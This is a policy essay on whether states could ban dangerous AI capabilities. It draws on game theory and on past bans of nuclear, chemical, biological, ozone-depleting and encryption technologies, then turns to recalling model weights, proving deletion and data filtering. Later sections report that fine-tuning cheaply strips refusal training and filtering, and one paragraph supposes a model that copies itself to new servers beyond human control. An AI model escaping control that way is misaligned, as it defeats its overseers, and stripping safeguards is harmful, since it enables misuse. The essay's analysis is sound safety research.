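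*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example involving superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. By the same reasoning, it should stop if inspections reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

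*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for how much the state cares about rivalry. If that number is 1 and a capability is worth 10 points, a state that matches its rival moves from −10 to 0, and a state that acquires the capability alone moves from 0 to 10. The gain is 10 either way, so in this formula a rival's restraint doesn't change the incentive to acquire the capability. In reality, a government that fears domination will care more about the first gain and will feel less pressure to acquire the capability when its rival stops, while a government that wants to dominate will care more about the second.

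Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put survival first, which makes fear a stronger motive than ambition. This is reasonable for many governments, but an agreement that relies on it will fail if the last holdout is driven by ambition. Other governments couldn't find out by asking, because an ambitious holdout would also claim to be afraid.

Reassurance is harder under a nonproliferation agreement, because some states keep the capability and the rest still have reason to fear those states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit in advance to limits on its use of powerful AI. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. But training doesn't reliably make models follow such documents, and proving to a foreign government that a model follows one would require solving several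 open technical problems.

### How much assurance would two rivals need?

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which everyone prefers cooperation but nobody wants to cooperate alone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats a pause in frontier AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Both use invented payoffs, and the important difference is the value of racing alone.

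| Outcome for a state | Katzke and Futerman | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0.6 |

(Katzke and Futerman's printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair, and the figures here follow that reading.)

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold is this low because they set the reward for joint restraint very high. A government that expected less from cooperation would want better evidence that its rival was holding back.

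In Gan's game, a state gains 0.7 by cheating if nobody notices. If its rival notices in time, the rival resumes its own programme and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32 per cent, which is well short of perfect inspection. The penalty requires no court or sanctions, since the rival only has to resume work. But a state that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The threshold is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but not one that is reckless or believes it can hide better than most.

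Gan calculates each state's payoffs from the value of survival, the value of controlling the technology and the risk of catastrophe. He assumes that risk is 10 per cent if both states pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. If the risk when one state races alone were 35 per cent instead, the payoff from successful cheating would fall from 3.2 to 2.45, just below the 2.5 from cooperating, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. So the two papers disagree mainly about how dangerous a secret programme is to the state that runs it.

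That danger differs between capabilities. A state that loses control of a superintelligence may be destroyed along with everyone else, so Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest there. A state that secretly keeps a hacking model runs a much smaller risk and can use the model to protect its own networks, so assurance alone is less likely to persuade it to comply.

Inspections also have to be worth their cost. In Gan's game, each state gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. A pause needs more monitoring the longer it lasts, because both sides keep accumulating chips, which would speed up a secret programme. At the start, a state six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. After two years it would need less than six months, so inspectors would have to find the programme sooner. In Gan's main example,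 monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The more informative result is that an agreement can become harder to sustain even if everyone obeys it and the gap between the two sides never changes. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his scenario, a cheating follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes work on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. So cheating would be worthwhile only if the follower could use its lead before losing it, for example by breaking into the leader's networks.

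Nearly continuous monitoring would make cheating less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, notes that a rival could abandon the agreement as soon as it detected a violation. The cheater would then have to gain a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

Gan's monitoring cost leaves out one of the main objections to inspection, that inspectors may learn things that help their own country in a war. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this risk is the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman consider the risk manageable for superintelligence, because building it would take huge, distinctive data centres that states could keep apart from their military systems. But they expect arms control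 over AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Hacking looks more like AI in general than like superintelligence, since attackers and defenders can use the same model.

### Unwilling, unable or out of reach

Payments and penalties work only on a holdout that is able to comply. India could not eliminate smallpox until it had help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that in theory free riding shouldn't have been a problem, either in eliminating the disease or in helping countries that lacked the capacity to eliminate it. Yet money for that help was hard to raise. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of similar problems across medicine, warns against accusing people of free riding when they lack access or trust.

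A government might fail to stop a banned training run because it wants the model, or because it has no inspectors who could recognise the run. If it wants the model, other states can raise the penalty, offer a payment or, if it is acting from fear, prove that they are holding back too. If it lacks inspectors, sanctions would make it poorer without improving its inspections. It needs trained staff, a register of advanced chips and money to maintain both. Other states can't always tell which problem they face, but they can test for it fairly well by offering this help for free. A government that turns away free inspectors is probably unwilling to stop the run, though it might also distrust the countries that sent them.

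If a company keeps training a banned model, the government of the country where it has its staff and data centres can usually fine it or shut it down. If that government chooses not to, other states can pressure it. But the company might move to a country that hasn't joined the agreement, which gives that country something to gain by staying out.

Criminal groups are much harder to influence. A gang that accepts money to delete a stolen model can keep a copy, and news of the payment will encourage other gangs to steal one. Penalties require identifying and arresting the members. A gang that wants the model for extortion won't give it up just because its rivals do, and a group that wants mass casualties may not care about punishment. The practical options are to keep such groups from obtaining the weights and the chips to run them, and to repair the systems they would attack so that a stolen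 model earns them less. Some governments protect gangs, and other states can bargain with those governments, which have trade and territory to lose.

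## What happened when states tried to ban other technologies everywhere?

Governments have tried to eliminate nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and strong encryption worldwide, or at least to limit who has them. The cases differ in whether production depends on scarce materials or machines, whether outsiders can detect violations, what a holdout gains, and whether the effort can ever end.

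### How far nuclear weapons spread

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the explosive material, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching enough uranium usually takes thousands of centrifuges, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Few companies make the specialised parts, and inspectors can visit the plants.

Even so, American leaders expected the weapons to spread quickly. In a 1960 debate quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five did. In 1963, as president, he warned that 15 to 25 states might have the weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly count, *Increasing focus on nuclear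 weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Kennedy's forecast was probably too high to begin with, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The forecast rested on a secret memorandum from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire the weapons by 1973. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) compares the memorandum with later intelligence. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually acquired the weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. American intelligence agencies made a much more accurate forecast three months after Kennedy's 1963 warning, concluding in an estimate now in the Wilson Center archive that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

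American analysts returned to the question in 1985 and attributed the slower spread mainly to weaker incentives. Governments had less to gain from the bomb than Washington had assumed, and building one had become more costly, partly because nuclear suppliers cooperated to restrict exports. In the model of a holdout given earlier, V, the value of keeping the capability, was low for most states that could have built a weapon. Japan and West Germany, for example, had American protection. Earlier analysts, whose papers the National Security Archive (2005) has published, thought that agreements could restrain national programmes but couldn't stop a determined government.

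The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the non proliferation treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists five states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has neither joined nor built nuclear weapons.

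South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six when it ended the programme in 1989. The Cold War was ending, the threats on its borders were receding, and its government wanted to escape international isolation. After South Africa joined the NPT, inspectors checked its old production records to see whether any enriched uranium was missing. They could do this because a plant produces a limited amount of enriched uranium and each kilogram can be in only one place. Inspectors couldn't use an AI model's training records to find out how many copies of the weights someone had made.

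Pakistan got around the bottleneck partly through theft. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home and used them to build an enrichment plant. He and a network of middlemen later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments, whose spies had penetrated the network, stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. It had bought designs years earlier but still had no working enrichment plant, because that required thousands of precisely machined parts and people who could run the centrifuges. The bottleneck still held Libya back after the designs had leaked, but Iran and North Korea both built centrifuge plants.

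The nuclear effort also has no end in sight. The NPT lets five states keep their weapons for now in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. Its members adopt review documents by consensus, and in May 2026 a review conference failed for the third time in a row. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the main cause was a dispute over a paragraph on Iran's violations. Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) also cites disagreement over the American and Israeli war on Iran. The treaty remains in force, but one member can block a joint response to cheating.

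### Would zero be stable?

The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that the world might become more dangerous if all nine nuclear-armed states gave up their weapons, because the states would still know how to build them.

Schelling thought it was most useful to ask how many nuclear weapons a government could make and how quickly. The United States needed about five years to build its first two, but a country that had already made some might need only weeks. Inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Schelling therefore expected the abolition of nuclear weapons to produce "a nervous world", in which each former nuclear power kept plans to rebuild its arsenal and to attack its rivals' facilities. In a crisis, each would fear finishing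 second, because the first to rearm could threaten the others or destroy their unfinished programmes.

The ability to rebuild might also keep the peace. A Hudson Institute paper suggests it could help deter cheating, because a state gains less by rearming if it knows its rivals will follow, an idea Schelling also considered. Much depends on how fast each side can rearm. If two rivals both need three weeks and can hide their workshops, starting first gains little. If one needs three weeks and the other three months, the faster one has more than two months to exploit its lead. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), wanted any abolition treaty to include clear rules on when major powers could rearm after a violation. Such rules might prevent panic, but states could use them only if they kept the means to rearm.

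Schelling's case for keeping the nuclear status quo has held up less well than his argument about a world with zero nuclear weapons. In 2009 he saw no sign of an arms race among the nuclear powers and expected substantial cuts. SIPRI reports that China now has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. SIPRI expects the world total, 12,187 warheads at the start of the year, to begin rising again.

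Schelling's problem would be harder to solve for an AI model that already exists, because a state could rearm by copying a file from a hidden disk. If nobody had ever trained the model, rearming would take longer because a violator would have to train it first. The instability would also depend on the capability. The first state to rebuild a few nuclear weapons could use them to destroy a rival's workshops, but the first to restore a hacking model couldn't necessarily stop its rivals from restoring theirs.

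### Chemical and biological weapons

States have come closer to total elimination with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them for all member states and provides for inspections. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, a job that took more than 30 years, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The treaty's inspectorate, OPCW (2023), announced that this completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes. Only four countries remained outside the treaty.

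Most armies lost little of value by giving up chemical weapons. Masks and protective suits make a gas attack less effective, and wind can blow the gas back at the attackers. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention could verify the destruction only of what governments had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, a nerve agent, killing more than 80 people. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but according to British investigators, its operatives used another nerve agent, Novichok, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Syria also attacked with chlorine, which a treaty can't eliminate because water companies need it.

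The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, joined it and then expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The equipment was not proof of weapons work, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for weapons can also grow them for vaccines.

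In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States said it suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and nobody could require an inspection of the plant. Other treaty members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Schelling thought that a government hiding plutonium had little to fear except a whistle-blower. Pasechnik's defection shows that this fear is justified, but the Soviet Union had already kept most of the programme secret for about 15 years, even with tens of thousands of people involved.

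### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The OECD recounts that the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989, and that its members later added more chemicals and brought the phase-out deadlines forward. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* notes that developing countries had a different timetable from developed ones.

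Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* why such treaties usually disappoint. To succeed, a treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply and require a substantial change, all at once. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it didn't oblige them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set modest limits, but the United States stayed out, and by 2005 Canada, which had joined, was emitting 30 per cent more than its target. If nearly 200 countries joined an AI treaty, that might likewise be only because it required very little of them.

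If only some countries restrict an industry, production can shift to the others, which Barrett calls leakage. Without a trade rule, countries outside the Montreal Protocol could have won customers whenever a member closed a CFC factory. But the treaty banned trade in the chemicals between members and non-members, which removed the outsiders' competitive advantage, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Together with the fund that helped bring in India and China, the ban left poor countries little reason to stay out.

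A credible trade threat may never have to be carried out. Barrett gives the example of American steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products such as Florida oranges, which it chose with the next US presidential election in mind. The United States dropped its tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

The Montreal Protocol also succeeded in part because chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, so people didn't have to give up refrigerators. A safer model that did the same useful work would similarly help an AI ban by lowering V, though there may be no such substitute for hacking.

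Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had found CFC-11 cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

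It took around five years to catch the violation, but large-scale cheating was very hard to hide for good because CFCs mix through the atmosphere, and scientists can measure them from other countries without anyone's permission. A copy of an AI model on a disk gives off nothing they could measure. The ozone layer could recover from the extra emissions, but five years would be a long time in AI.

### Encryption software

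Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the postwar period, the American government classed encryption products as munitions and required companies to get a licence to export them. It wanted its spies to be able to read foreign messages and was not trying to ban encryption worldwide, but the export controls are still a useful test of whether a government can hold back software.

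By the early 1990s the export rules depended largely on the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a 40-bit message in about a month. Exporters could get streamlined approval for some 40-bit products, but the government generally refused licences for products with longer keys.

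The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere.

Encryption software spread despite US export controls. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon reached users abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could read easily, and the government didn't challenge it. In another case, according to a history of the dispute by the think tank New America, officials let an engineer export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

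By 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, generally about as good as American ones. Holdouts gained the business that American companies had to turn down, the reverse of what happened under the Montreal Protocol. In January 2000 the American government removed most restrictions on retail encryption products.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for this retreat. The internet had created a huge demand for secure communication, and programmers around the world were sharing code that no single company controlled. Exporters were challenging the rules in court as a limit on free speech, and a bill to relax them was advancing in Congress. Even the armed forces wanted companies to build strong encryption into ordinary products, because custom-made products cost too much.

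So easy copying was not the only reason the controls ended. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Whitfield Diffie had helped to invent modern encryption and was a prominent critic of the government's plans for it, so he had no reason to overstate the policy's success. But for much of that time encryption was specialised equipment with few civilian buyers, which made the controls easy to maintain.

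Export restrictions on encryption continued to weaken security long after they were relaxed. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force some web browsers to fall back on the weak export-grade keys, which had remained unnoticed in software for 15 years after most of the restrictions ended.

### Do open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that export controls work reasonably well for goods that officials can trace and much less well for software that anyone can copy. This is convincing for a model that its developer has already released. Nothing in the history of the encryption program PGP suggests that a government could recall a file that thousands of people want and have already downloaded.

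The comparison with encryption is less convincing for a model that nobody has trained yet. Zimmermann could write PGP largely by himself, and hundreds of foreign companies could produce encryption as good as the American products. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, since both need large amounts of equipment that few companies make. The comparison applies after a model is released, so a government that accepts it has more reason to act before release.

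Like Khan's centrifuge designs, a company's secret model weights can be copied without the owner losing them. But Libya had the designs and still couldn't enrich uranium, while someone who steals weights has a finished model. Stealing weights is therefore worse than stealing designs, and closer to stealing a bomb that the thief can duplicate.

Governments may have some control over who runs AI models that they lacked over encryption, because the largest open models need data-centre hardware, whereas PGP worked on an ordinary home computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that people can already run smaller, compressed models on consumer machines. The hardware requirement therefore limits access to a capability only until a model small enough for those machines has it.

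Encryption also had a strong coalition behind it, because it protected people's messages and businesses needed it to trade safely online. A model that finds software flaws would attract similar support. A model whose only unusual skill was designing pathogens would attract far less, and a government might keep controls on it for longer, even though both models are files.

### What went with success

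| Technology | Is there a physical bottleneck? | Can outsiders see violations? | What does a holdout gain? | Can the effort stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Often, but not small hidden stocks | Deterrence and influence | No |
| Chemical weapons | Weak, since many ingredients have civilian uses | Partly, through inspections | Little against a well-equipped army | No |
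| Biological weapons | Weak, since vaccine plants use similar equipment | Rarely | Little for a state with nuclear weapons | No |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Some, in chemical plants | Yes, in the air, after a delay | Lower costs, but lost trade | Mostly, though monitoring continues |
| Encryption | Very little once personal computers were common | Yes, sellers advertised openly | Customers and private communication | The United States largely gave up |

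The outcomes of these bans track how much a holdout stood to gain more closely than any other factor. Most states gave up chemical weapons and CFCs, which were worth little to them or had substitutes. A few states wanted nuclear weapons badly and got them, and the controls on encryption collapsed as more people came to need it. Physical bottlenecks mattered most where the gain was high, as in Libya's nuclear program. Detecting a violation helped when someone could act on it, as China's government did over CFC-11, but did little good after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

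The Soviet biological programme doesn't fit this pattern, because it added little to a huge nuclear arsenal. It may have continued partly because many Soviet officials believed the United States was cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, so a weapon of doubtful value seemed worth keeping.

These cases can't establish which feature causes success. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only five rows. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since governments find it easier to ban weapons they no longer want. And the record includes only the cheating that somebody discovered. In 1988, a year before Pasechnik defected, the ban on biological weapons looked far more successful than it was.

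All five efforts began after the technology already existed, whereas some proposals for AI would require acting before it does. The closest anyone came to that was in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activities, after which the Americans would give up their bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

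## Can a dangerous model be recalled once it has been trained or released?

The United States could have dismantled its handful of bombs and handed over the plutonium if the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's plan, but a company that hands over a trained AI model may still have other copies. The number of copies, and who could delete them, depends on where the model is between the start of training and public release.

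### From the first checkpoint to public download

Copies exist before the model is finished. Barnett points out that developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with copies of the weights spread across them, and save many checkpoints along the way. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights, from which engineers can resume training if something breaks. In an invented example, a company that saves one checkpoint a day for 90 days and stores each in two places has 180 files. The early ones are poor models, but the last few may be almost as capable as the finished one. At this stage every copy should be inside one company, which can delete them all if its records are complete. (The smallpox vials found near Washington in 2014 show that honest people lose track of what they have stored.)

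Once customers start using the model, the company runs many copies at once, in its own or rented data centres. It can withdraw the service at any time, which stops customers from using the model but does not delete the files.

A company can give a limited group access to a model without sharing its weights. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview while Anthropic keeps the weights, so it can end their access. If a company sends out the weights instead, each recipient can copy them, and removing the model requires every recipient to cooperate. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

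Once a model's weights are public, nobody knows how many copies exist. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face could take the page down, but that would only prevent new downloads from it. Users also compress and adapt the models they download, so a search for files identical to the original would miss many copies.

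A future model might copy itself. Barnett considers a released model that can obtain computing power and move to new servers without human help. He cites a RAND report on ways to stop such a model, including disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet worldwide. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

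### Why deletion is so hard to prove

Suppose a state has trained a dangerous model and agrees with a rival to destroy it. Its engineers wipe every disk in the data centre while the rival's inspectors watch. The inspectors know those disks are empty, but not whether a copy of the model exists elsewhere. To find out, they would need a complete record of where the weights had been copied or moved since the first checkpoint.

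Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He doubts that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would solve it, because someone might extract the weights from the hardware without leaving a trace. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief, since it controls the machines and most computer security is designed to protect owners from outsiders.

A state that deletes every copy of a dangerous model cannot prove it by showing inspectors empty disks, because a state that kept a copy could show them the same thing. A rival may therefore still treat the honest state as a cheat, which gives that state less reason to delete the model.

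It is easier to prove that a model is present than that it is absent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure areas on chips that could show that the model a state submits for testing is the one it uses. No such test can rule out a copy on an unplugged disk. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistle-blower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of promises, but these would probably work less well for a hidden copy, because a single engineer can keep one on a disk. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, stayed largely secret for about 15 years.

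Inspectors would have an easier job if the weights had never left the data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to secure a data centre well enough to keep the weights inside, and then to monitor it closely. A model's answers are short texts, so the data centre could serve its customers through a connection too slow to copy the weights quickly. At one megabyte a second, the connection could carry more than 150,000 words a second, but a 1.4-terabyte file of weights would take 16 days. Compressing the file would shorten that, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out.

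These precautions have to be in place before training starts. Barnett recommends that if someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for leaks. But he warns that the weights may already have leaked before monitoring begins.

A company worried that criminals will steal its model can remove that risk by deleting every copy, even if it can't prove it has done so. Proof becomes necessary when a government deletes a model to persuade a rival to do the same.

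### The hardware needed to run one copy

If inspectors can't find the file, they might look for the machines that run it. The number of machines can be very small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description of the company's earlier flagship model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights, stored at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

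One widely used type of accelerator, a chip built for AI work, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1,410 gigabytes, just enough for the weights. The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing, so an operator would need a few more accelerators or a compressed model. Compression usually lowers quality somewhat, but it is already common. For example, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3 from the outside developer QuantTrio, runs on a single server with eight accelerators.

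Memory is the main constraint on running Kimi K3 because the model does little calculation for its size. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 per cent, for each token (a word or piece of a word). But it uses different parameters for different tokens, so all of them have to be available.

Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs by Barnett's figures, while running one takes roughly a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as many.

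A thief with ten accelerators would still have less capacity than the developer. Ten accelerators run one copy of the model, which can handle a limited number of requests at a time, while a company with 10,000 could run about a thousand copies. One copy may be enough for someone who wants to break into a single network, but a thousand would be far more useful for automating AI research, so limits on chips could still restrict what a thief does with the file.

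### Which safeguards survive release

Monitoring, bans, repairs and classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse) protect a closed model only while the company runs the model itself. None of these safeguards is in the weights, so people who download the weights run the model without them.

A copied model file keeps only the safeguards that the developer trained into it. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse such methods easily. People usually do this by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on chosen material. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

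Developers have tried to build safeguards that resist tampering, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. They also found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents might therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

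### Keeping the capability out of the weights

If users can remove the safeguards a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this using biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Their software checked every training document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. The researchers either discarded the rest or had a small language model judge each one. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

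The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, with and without the filter. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the filtered topics, and no better than chance on one type of question. The filtered models also held up well when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

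However, fine-tuning a small model for ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They assume that the 17 hours on two GPUs reported by O'Brien and colleagues covered four fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost about $170 at the same hourly rate, which a hobbyist could still easily afford.

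The harder part for an attacker may be getting the right text and knowing how to train a model on it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that suitable material isn't always available and that some groups lack the skill. Filtering is therefore more useful against a novice than against a state laboratory, which can assemble its own data.

Filtering also removes facts without removing the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, so a model that can search the web may recover much of the filtered information. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document can read it without a model's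 help. This reply is fair where the danger lies in a single fact, but it is weaker where a novice needs help to understand and combine many documents.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at the rest, and the gap was wider in larger models. But most of the effect came from one family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost at most about $80.

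Restoring a model with 3 billion parameters took three to six times as much computation as restoring one with 650 million, roughly in line with the increase in size. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost around $80,000. That would deter most amateurs, but it is trivial compared with the cost of training such a model from scratch.

Developers may be able to raise the cost of an attack further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Between rounds of ordinary training, which adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting text, they adjusted the weights to make it worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous material. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took an attacker over 20 times as much medical text as it did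 after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $80 attack on the protein model, the attack would cost about $1,600. That would be a large improvement for a safeguard, but $1,600 is still a small sum for a criminal group.

A company that keeps its weights closed could also use filtering to limit how many copies of a model have a dangerous capability. It could offer the filtered model to the public and train the missing material back into a second copy for approved scientists. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that a developer could do this retraining fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find it quite expensive. However, the company would have to guard the restored copy as well.

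### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has tried filtering on a model close to the frontier. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by training Kimi K3 much further, and it published the weights by early November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed during this training that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

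Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. It tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version on 81.0 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the earlier Kimi K3's score as 33.3 per cent. The additional training would therefore have raised the score by 57 points without the filter. The filter removed fewer than 10 of those points, so the released model is still much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

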